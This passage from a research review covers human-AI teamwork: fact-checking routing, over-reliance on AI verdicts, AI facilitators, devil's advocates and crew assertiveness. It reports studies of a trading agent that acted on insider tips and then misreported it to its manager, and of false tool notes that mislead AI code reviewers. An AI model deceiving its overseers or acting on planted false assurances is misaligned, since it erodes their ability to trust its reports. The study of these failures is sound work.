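Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested it on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a verdict.

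The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became the checker's answer, and the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict became its confidence score, from 50% to 100%. The score was fairly well calibrated, meaning that the checker was right about as often as its score implied.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote of five or six. An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, still below the AI. A manager who saw only these totals would probably remove the human reviewers.

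But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences corrected a net total of about 30, or 1.6% of the whole set, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because people decided only one sentence in seven. The result also somewhat favours the method, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the result. Other cut-offs below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

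### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The people who took the doubtful cases had worked unaided. Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI checker could help people on the sentences where it was less reliable than they were. They divided a pool of crowd workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output: search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts, confidence scores, or a short debate between two opposed arguments.

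Only one display clearly improved accuracy. It showed the search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict, and people who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. The reason becomes clear when the sentences the AI had judged correctly are separated from the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
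|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The "about 45%" is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped people a great deal when the AI was right but hurt them slightly more when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on about two sentences in five, the harm cancelled most of the help. If the AI had been right on 95% of the sentences people checked, the same display would have looked excellent. The best display therefore depends on which cases reach people, so an organiser who tests displays on all cases but then sends people only the doubtful ones may choose the wrong one.

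People shown quotations had to draw their own conclusions, while people shown a verdict could skip that step. The AI copied the quotations word for word from web pages, so they could be sound and relevant even when its conclusion from them was wrong. Selecting the quotations also seems to have helped, because people who saw only the unselected search results did no better than people without help.

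People who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had wrong, so the score did not help them recognize when to distrust the verdict. One likely reason is that routing had already selected the sentences for low confidence. Every sentence in the experiment had a confidence of 75% or less, so the score was of little use in identifying which of those verdicts were wrong.

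Warnings and money did not solve the problem either. The interface repeatedly warned that the AI's output could mislead. In a separate test, people could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw verdicts and reasoning still did worse than unaided people where the AI was wrong. The debate display did not cause over-reliance, but it also did not help people where the AI was right, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. This is a weak test of debate because, as Jain and colleagues point out, they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as any other.

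People will read evidence if it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two source documents were one click away on the same page, and about 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% followed the links. Written explanations reduced this reading. Of the participants given an explanation, 55% to 57% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of those without one.

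Everyone in that experiment saw the AI's verdict, and they used it 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Showing the evidence evidently did not cancel the verdict's effect. Because the page did not name the sources, some participants also took statistics in a document as a sign of a reliable source. A team that shows quotations should say where each one comes from.

### Why the benefit faded with practice

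To test how evidence-only help would affect the full system, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with that display, about six for each sentence. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 71.3% for the original unaided raters. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study.

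Some of that improvement probably came from practice. The new round was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, and its results were compared with ratings from people who were mostly new to the task. In a later round with the same pool, individuals working unaided were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with unaided majority votes reached 90.3%, and routing with evidence-assisted votes reached 90.5%. The evidence made no significant difference on the doubtful sentences.

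The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, had become harmful. People who saw it were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided people. Practised raters may have been able to find and weigh good sources themselves, so the quotations helped them little, while a wrong verdict could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. The experiment does not establish this, since the less able raters may also have stopped taking part. A team that tests a display on new reviewers should test it again some months later, including a few cases that reviewers handle unaided for comparison.

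### How much people could add

Fact-checking suits this arrangement unusually well, because the evidence is on the web and the AI's confidence was informative. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters and compared three-person majority votes with two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

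Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for people without AI help and 65.3% for Sonnet. Whether combining them could help depends on how often each was right when the other was wrong. Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* as the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and the *risk* of letting people decide as the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
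|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either Sonnet or people had it. It would be right on 78.0%, made up of the 65.3% that Sonnet got right and the 12.7% that only people got right. Neither answer is right on the remaining 22.0%.

The gain over the better of the two sides is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points. If the risk were zero, people would be right whenever the AI was, so the team could use the people's answers alone, and if the opportunity were zero, it could use the AI's alone. Pairing two equally accurate reviewers may give a large gain or none, depending on whether they fail on the same items.

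#### Why people complement an AI better than a second AI does

If people and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items (37.5% × 34.7%). Both were wrong on 22%, so their errors overlap, as one would expect when some items are hard. Shi and colleagues put the correlation at 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical patterns of success and failure. A perfect router choosing between the two models would reach 74.9% accuracy on the test items, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one choosing between people and either model.

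A less accurate reviewer can be the more useful partner. People were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

On some tasks, the disagreements between people and Sonnet went mostly one way. On tasks that spelled out what a household robot should do, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted. In reports by a trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive where people judged them correctly. The reverse happened on only two honest reports, but people also missed four deceptive ones that Sonnet caught.

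In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found similar divisions with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. People did well at spotting social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model did better at technical threats and questions that required several linked searches.

These comparisons don't establish the cause. A likely explanation is that AI models develop similar tendencies because they are trained on much the same text by similar methods, while people bring experience that the text conveys less well. If so, adding a second AI reviewer, or pooling several, gives less protection than the reviewers' accuracy suggests. The figures come from only two models and from crowd workers, and experts might add more or make different mistakes.

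### When help makes people repeat the AI's errors

The 12.7% opportunity exists only while people judge for themselves. Shi and colleagues also tried two kinds of AI help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence score. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest for the person.

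Help hardly changed average accuracy, which was 62.5% without it, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, people who saw candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided people. On items that Gemini got wrong, people with subtasks were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for unaided people. On items the model got right, people did 7.3 points better with candidate answers and 11.5 points better with subtasks.

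This hurts a team that wants to combine human and AI judgments. When people see the candidate answers, the share of items they get right and Sonnet gets wrong shrinks to about 7.1% (20.6% of the 34.7% that Sonnet had wrong). The highest accuracy a perfect router could reach falls from 78.0% to about 72.4%. People look as accurate overall as before, but more of their correct answers are on items the AI already had right.

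In one of the trading reports, for example, an agent that had bought shares after repeated insider tips told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. The dataset labels this report honest because it disclosed the tips, and three unaided people also judged it honest. Three other people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which gave a reason for each possibility. All three called the report deceptive, but with less confidence than the unaided people had in the opposite answer. They seem to have accepted Sonnet's case for deception despite having doubts.

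When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% of the time on the dataset of preferred replies. The subtasks also often left people little to contribute. On questions of cultural knowledge, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and cannot show that people were assigned at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The pattern does agree with earlier work by Xu and colleagues, who showed people a model's two most likely answers on items where it was unsure. People did 17.4 points better where the model was right and 5.3 points better where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. In that study, seeing the two answers did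 not make people less accurate where the model was wrong, but it did not clearly help them catch the model's errors.

### Why routing gained almost nothing

Even unaided judgments are useful only if the team can tell whose answer to take. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. On average, routing still did 0.3 points worse than the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

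Routing needs a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three human raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time. These scores are too weak to find the 12.7% of items on which people should overrule Sonnet without also picking up many of the 15.5% on which they should not.

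Models can also be consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time on 39 items that people answered correctly, so a rule based on consistency never sent those items to people. With Gemini, one fitted rule always chose the AI's answer, and another chose it on 98% of questions. Under either rule, the measured benefit of having people on the team would be close to zero, however good their judgments were.

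Xu and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. Their model was right on 68.9% of the test items and people were right on 49.9%, but people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9%. The best routing reached 69.3%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance in a study of that size. On their three deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

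### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies tested different displays, so their results do not contradict each other. The display that worked in the fact-checking study showed evidence without a verdict, which Shi and colleagues did not test. They offered candidate answers with rationales and partly completed subtasks, which are closer to the displays that led fact-checkers into over-reliance.

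The fact-checking study also had better conditions for routing. Its AI checker searched the web and was markedly less accurate when its confidence was low, so a simple confidence cut-off identified cases where people did better. Deception and preference tasks offer fewer decisive quotations, and a model's confidence in them is a weaker sign that it is right. Shi and colleagues also fitted their rules on separate training items, and two of their datasets had no training items. That is a harder and more realistic test than choosing a cut-off on the same data used to report results.

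Their results on factual questions support this reading. Sonnet answered 81.2% of the test questions correctly and unaided people 80.4%, while a routing rule that combined them reached 86.2%. Gemini alone answered 89.2% correctly, and routing added almost nothing. People who saw candidate answers to the same questions were right only 53.3% of the time, apparently in part because the model that wrote the candidates could not search the web.

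So the fact-checking result may well hold for work with checkable sources and an AI that is unsure when it should be. Someone building a team for other work can test whether it applies by having people and the AI separately judge the same few hundred items with known answers, then filling in the four cells of the table above. If the opportunity is near zero, people's verdicts will not improve accuracy on that kind of item. If it is large but confidence does not predict which items offer it, the team needs another way to settle disagreements, such as having each side state its evidence.

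### What an AI reviewer should see

AI reviewers face the same problem when they read the output of other tools. Many systems for finding security flaws first analyse the code with a conventional program, then pass its notes to a language model. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when the notes are false. They took pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and showed models either true or invented notes about the same operations. Some invented notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing.

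False assurances lowered one DeepSeek model's rate of finding real flaws from 75% to 64%. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check, which it then found. Across seven other models from four companies, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did. Some models were little affected by either, partly because they flagged nearly everything. True notes barely improved accuracy.

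These models would therefore have lost little if the tool's notes had been withheld. Prompting a model to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. A team that wants to use the notes can instead check each one against the code in a separate step and then show the model which notes failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model when the notes gave false assurances, and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model the gain was about half as large and could have been chance, so the check needs testing on whichever model the team uses.

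## Drawing out evidence from junior, quiet or unsure members

Written notes collected before a meeting will bring out some, but not all, of the facts that only one member knows. In the payment example, the junior engineer may leave the old double-charging fault off the form, unsure whether it is relevant to this change. Someone then has to draw it out during the discussion.

A facilitator is a person or AI that steers a discussion without judging the question. Few review meetings have a trained one, partly because of cost. Alsobay and colleagues found that 316 facilitators advertising in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. A language model would cost far less, so several research groups have tested whether one can do the job.

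### How an AI facilitator decides when to speak

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built a facilitator for groups of three who discuss a decision in a text chat. It works in a loop:

1. Every ten seconds, a program checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, a language model (GPT-5) reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.
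3. The program compares the highest score with a threshold of 70. If the score is 70 or lower, the facilitator stays silent.
4. If the score is higher, GPT-5 writes a message of fewer than 75 words.
5. The program checks whether anyone has posted in the meantime. If so, it discards the message and starts again. Otherwise it sends the message to one member or to the whole group.

The three interventions are a summary, a nudge and a devil's advocate message. The summary lists what members have said so far about each option, and its score rises when the group discusses several things at once or repeats itself. The nudge invites a particular member to contribute, and its score rises when someone has not spoken for eight to ten lines or has made only general remarks without naming a specific fact. The devil's advocate message argues for an option the group is about to reject, and its score rises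 when everyone agrees quickly and without objection. Each score falls if the facilitator has recently made the same intervention.

Suppose the payment reviewers have exchanged a few messages. The senior engineer says that the tests pass, the AI reviewer agrees and the junior engineer types "yeah". The scoring model might score a summary at 30, a nudge at 75 and a devil's advocate message at 85 (these numbers are invented). The facilitator would then challenge the approval, but it has no information about double charging and can use only what is already in the chat. If the junior engineer still says nothing, the devil's advocate score drops because of the recent challenge, and the nudge becomes the likely next step. A weakness of this design is that the facilitator sends only the highest-scoring message, so the nudge that might have produced the missing fact has to wait.

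The facilitator never saw the facts about the options and could not determine the right answer. But the instructions for the version that wrote to the whole group listed the topics on which each member held private information. They might show, for example, that one member had been told about a candidate's teaching, but not whether the teaching was good. This is a considerable advantage when deciding whom to ask about what. A review team could give its own facilitator something similar, such as a list of who has worked on which part of the system.

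### Public and private prompts

Córdova and colleagues tested the facilitator on 138 groups of three strangers, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone knew four of them, and each member knew two more that the others did not. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but only one of A's four was known to the whole group.

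A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. Each remaining group had one facilitator that wrote to everyone. The right candidate was chosen by 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without a facilitator and by 26 of 46 (56.5%) with each kind of facilitator.

The two kinds were equally accurate, but groups with a shared facilitator disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitation raised the average only to 1.9, an increase that could easily be due to chance. It halved the repetition of facts everyone already knew, after adjusting for how much the groups talked and how many facts they covered.

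Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions. Some of those with private facilitators disliked that each member was getting different messages. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which private nudges worked better than public ones, so it is still unclear which approach is better. A private prompt might be more useful to a junior member who doesn't want a senior colleague to see that she needed prompting, but the experiment didn't test this because its groups had no differences in rank.

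#### Did the groups share more, or use the facts better?

Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group had, by the end of the discussion, seen or heard enough information to favor A. The table sorts these counts into two rows and gives the number of groups in each that then voted unanimously for A.

| Members with enough facts to prefer A | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
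|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The shared facilitator increased the number of groups in which most members had enough facts from 18 to 23. But if the facilitated groups had turned facts into correct votes only as often as the unfacilitated groups did, about 16 of the 46 would have succeeded, one more than without a facilitator. Most of the gain seems to have come from groups making better use of what members knew, and with private facilitators all of the gain came from this.

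These numbers are small and depend on how the researchers counted. If a member wrote "A has the most exceptionals" without naming any, the researchers did not count this as disclosing a fact, although the message could still help the others.

One of two likely reasons why facilitated groups used their facts better is the summary, which nearly everyone received. It listed how many "exceptional" ratings each candidate had so far, and that count determined the right answer. Software reviews can't be decided by a count like this. A change with two minor benefits and one risk of double charging shouldn't be approved just because it has more benefits than risks, so a facilitator that kept a tally of points for and against could mislead the team.

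The other is that the facilitator helped groups to agree. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so a two-to-one vote for A counted as a failure. Facilitated groups sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from winning over a last hesitant member. Winning over that member would help less in a team that decides by majority or lets any member block approval.

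The experiment tested the three interventions together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because a member didn't vote at the end.

### More facts and the same decisions

Alsobay and colleagues had groups of five choose a host city, and they included two comparisons that Córdova and colleagues lacked. Some groups saw a single message at the start, telling them that people might have different information and that they should encourage everyone to share it. Others had a sixth participant as facilitator, who received the same basic instructions as the AI. The AI, GPT-4o, wrote to the whole group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

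The AI got groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator did. It also brought out more facts than the opening message or the human facilitators, who had no special training, and neither of these had a clear effect. Part of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. In 61% of groups with the AI, every member added at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. The most talkative member of each group did not add more than before.

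The AI seems to have managed this by calling on people directly. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, about a quarter of whom never did so. Some participants said this reminded them to share, but one said it felt like being singled out. The AI also wrote roughly seven times as much as the human facilitators over ten minutes, with messages averaging 79 words against their nine. Participants found it more distracting, although they rated it better at encouraging people to share and at summarising.

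None of this led the groups to choose the best city more often. Of the groups with the AI, 23% chose it, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference within the range of chance. Alsobay and colleagues then calculated what each group would have chosen by counting the pros and cons its members had mentioned. With this method, 60% of unfacilitated groups and 63% of groups with the AI would have picked the best city.

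In at least 29% of unfacilitated groups and 40% of groups with the AI, members mentioned enough facts to favour the best city, but the group chose another. In those groups the evidence was lost at the last of the four points described earlier, where colleagues hear a fact but the decision stays the same. A facilitator that only draws out more facts can do little about this. Facts about the city that everyone had preferred at the start were also more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about the best city. However, the count treats every fact as equally important, and a group might reasonably care more about transport than humidity.

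### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 3 | 5 |
| First preferences | One member for each candidate | All members led towards the same wrong city |
| Rule for the best option | Most "exceptional" ratings | Members weighed pros and cons themselves |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| When the AI wrote | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed |
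| Devil's advocate | Yes | No |
| Compared with | No facilitator | No facilitator, opening message, human facilitator |
| Counted as success | All three vote for the best option | A majority reports choosing the best option |
| Success without and with AI | 32.6% and 56.5% | 31% and 23% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments. Based on the published figures, a 95% confidence interval for the facilitator's effect runs from about 4 to 44 percentage points better in the first experiment and from about 23 points worse to 6 points better in the second, so the two intervals barely overlap.

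The experiments differ in so many ways, though, that the results can't show which difference mattered. The newer model or the better timing may have helped, but I would put more weight on the first preferences.

Córdova and colleagues note that their members did not all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. In every group, one member's facts pointed to the right one, so the right answer had a supporter from the beginning, whereas in the city task it had none.

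A review team that arrives ready to approve is closer to the city task, so its organiser should expect less from a facilitator than the first experiment suggests. Running the same facilitator with groups that have each kind of starting preference would test this directly.

### When the AI holds some of the evidence

Unlike a facilitator, an AI reviewer often brings facts of its own. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 teams of German-speaking students to choose the best of four pilots for an airline. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that had every fact about the candidates. In the rest, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

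| Team | Chose the best pilot | Mentioned unshared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 7 of 25 (28%) | 39% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 19 of 28 (68%) | 79% |
| Two people and an AI with one share | 8 of 28 (29%) | 58% |

Picking at random would have been right 25% of the time. The AI that held one share of the facts led teams to mention more unshared facts, and teams discussed the AI's facts at length, but they chose no better than people alone. As in the city task, more sharing did not produce better decisions.

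Alex's recommendations were part of the problem. When Alex held only one share of the facts, those facts favoured a wrong candidate, so it recommended one. Teams followed that advice 41% of the time. They also questioned Alex more and trusted it somewhat less than teams whose AI had all the facts. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people distrust facts that no colleague can confirm, as is the case when only the AI holds them, but they did not test this explanation separately.

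Alex's facts were correct and useful in both conditions, but the quality of its verdict depended on how many of the facts it had. An AI reviewer with only part of the file should therefore state what it knows, where it found it and which records it has not seen, and hold its recommendation until the team has pooled its facts. Even when the AI had all the facts, nine of 28 teams chose the wrong pilot. Both results come from a model several generations old.

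The study also supports the point about first preferences. Of the 15 teams that chose correctly without a fully informed AI, 14 included at least one person who had preferred the right pilot before the discussion.

### Dissent under rank

The participants in these experiments were equals, but *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a difference in rank. Its 24 groups each had four Korean participants, three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions stressed stability and the junior's stressed bold results, so the junior usually disagreed with the rest. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same pay in the end.

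Each group discussed two business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader, once without AI and once with it. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question about the majority's view. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about the private channel, and because the AI was already posting objections, they could not tell which ones came from the junior.

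| Junior's average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and anonymous relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors, but juniors did not feel noticeably safer. Some said the discussion flowed more easily, or that they no longer stood out as the only person who disagreed. The seniors' ratings changed little in any condition.

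*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits from AI counterarguments in 12 groups. The junior's safety score under counterarguments and the spread of the scores are identical in the two papers, so the papers almost certainly describe the same groups and should not be counted as separate results.

#### Why anonymous relaying backfired

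The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe, and this effect was large and clear. Juniors who used it wrote about a fifth more text than juniors without AI, but they sent no more messages, and the increase in text was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence that relaying raised participation is therefore weak.

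The interviews suggest why. Seniors gave the AI's messages little weight. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an ordinary counterargument, but a junior whose relayed message was ignored could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait up to eight messages for it to speak. Some felt that the AI's rewording was too formal or no longer quite theirs.

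Neither kind of AI help gave the junior much more influence on the outcome. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so those decisions can't be counted as errors, and the experiment doesn't show whether either design would catch more errors. The instructions also gave the junior a different opinion, not a fact that the seniors lacked. A senior can dismiss a preference for bold candidates more easily than a record of customers charged twice.

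Relaying a fact may also reveal its source. If only one person in the room worked on the earlier payment fault, a message that mentions it identifies that person, whatever name is on the message. In a small team, anonymity therefore protects people least when they share evidence that only they have. The channel can also carry mistaken objections. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes an early version of the system, warns that amplifying minority views without checking them may introduce new biases.

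For teams that still need such a channel, perhaps because someone could lose their job for disagreeing openly, Lee and colleagues recommend letting the sender see the reworded message, edit it and choose when to post it. They also suggest requiring the group to respond to each AI objection before deciding, for example with a short reply or a rating. That would address the seniors' habit of ignoring the AI, which is probably the more important fault. Telling everyone that the channel exists would be more honest than the arrangement in the experiment, and seniors who later discovered a hidden channel might trust neither the AI nor the junior.

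### Assigned and genuine dissent

Teams used devil's advocates long before they had AI. A devil's advocate is a person or AI assigned to argue against the emerging consensus. The usual objection is that everyone knows the advocate may not believe the argument.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which psychologists tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two others also favoured a low award. In some versions another person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so the only difference was whether participants believed the speaker was sincere. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

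The assigned advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of groups' solutions. They compared a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view was unknown. The genuine dissenter did better than all three. So advocates were less useful when the group knew they had been assigned the role, even if they believed the argument.

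In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority draws its power from being unanimous. One person who openly disagrees frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong.

Another advantage of genuine dissenters is that they usually have a reason for disagreeing. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment with 135 groups, members disagreed because they had seen different facts, and arguing for their preferences gave them a reason to mention those facts. An assigned advocate may know nothing that the others don't. If the senior engineer asks the AI reviewer to argue against the payment change, it may produce several plausible objections but none about double charging. The team may then answer them all and approve the change with more confidence.

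An AI devil's advocate is always assigned, so these studies give reason to expect little from it. Unlike a person, though, it can't be punished for disagreeing. The evidence so far is mixed. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested advocates that challenged either the group's majority or the recommendation of another AI model. Challenging the AI's recommendation seemed to help groups judge when to rely on it. This is an early result with older models, but it suggests that when an AI reviewer recommends approval, a second AI could usefully argue against that recommendation, without any person having to contradict a colleague.

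Written questions may have some of the same effect. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students each revised a website proposal alone. Both an argumentative AI and a written guide to stakeholder conflicts led them to reconsider more than plain reflection did, although the AI raised more opposing views.

### Choosing an intervention

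An organiser who has private notes from before the meeting can often find a genuine dissenter instead of appointing one. If the junior engineer puts the chance of an error at 30% and everyone else puts it at 5%, the facilitator can ask about the reasons for the 30% estimate. When nobody has written anything down, a question about something the person knows about is likely to work better than a general invitation to speak. "You worked on the billing fault last year. Could this change cause the same thing?" gives an unsure person something specific to answer. "Does anyone have concerns?" lets everyone stay silent, and "We haven't heard from you" draws attention to a person's silence without helping them speak.

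The table matches each intervention to the point where evidence is lost. The matches are judgements based on the experiments above, because none of them tested the interventions one at a time on real reviews.

| Intervention | Where it may help | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public question to a named member | The fact is unsaid because the member is quiet or unsure | The member feels singled out, or gives the answer a senior wants |
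| Private prompt to one member | The fact is unsaid and a public question would embarrass the member | Others distrust messages they cannot see, and the member may still not tell the group |
| Shared summary | Someone stated the fact and the group moved on | It leaves out whatever nobody has said, and long messages crowd out the discussion |
| AI with access to the whole file | Nobody noticed the fact | With only part of the file, it may recommend the wrong option |
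| AI devil's advocate | The group agrees too early, or accepts another AI's recommendation | It has no new facts, and people ignore it or find more reasons for their first view |
| Genuine dissenter, asked to explain | The group has heard the fact but has not changed its decision | There may be no dissenter, or rank may make dissent costly |
| Anonymous relaying through an AI | The fact is unsaid because the member fears a senior | Seniors ignore it, the member feels less safe, and the fact may reveal its source |

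## Wording an assertion so that others can check it

A facilitator's question may get the junior engineer to speak, but if the reply is only "I'm not sure about that setting", the senior engineer has to work out what the worry is, whether it is justified and what to do about it, and may be too busy to bother. An assertion spares the listener that work by stating what is wrong, the evidence for it, its consequence and the action requested.

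*Safety behaviours* (2025), a training booklet for pilots from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority, describes two accidents in which part of this was missing. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The KLM crew could hear the controller ask the Pan Am crew to report when they were off the runway, and the Pan Am crew agree. The KLM flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" and repeated the question when the captain did not catch it. The captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither the engineer nor the co-pilot objected further, and seconds later the planes collided, killing 583 people. The engineer probably asked because of the radio call, but he did not mention the call to the captain.

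Seventy-three people died when Avianca flight 052 ran out of fuel near New York. The crew had told controllers about their fuel problem but had not declared an emergency. Controllers had kept them waiting for 1 hour and 17 minutes when the crew reported that they could wait only five minutes more, were running out of fuel and could not reach their alternate airport. The captain had told the first officer to say that they were in an emergency, but the first officer had radioed, "I think we need priority." The controllers later said that they would have responded at once to "Mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency", but none of them understood "priority" that way.

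A warning therefore needs a signal that makes the listener stop and pay attention, and facts that the listener can check. The forms of warning that crews and hospital staff learn generally supply the signal better than the facts.

### The five-part statement

The US Coast Guard's *Team Coordination Training Student Guide* (1998) teaches a five-part message. In the sample message, the quartermaster of the watch, who tracks the ship's position, warns the officer of the deck, who is in charge of the ship at the time.

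| Part | In the sample | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Addresses the officer by title | The listener does not notice the warning |
| Concern | The quartermaster is "very concerned" | The listener takes it for a routine remark |
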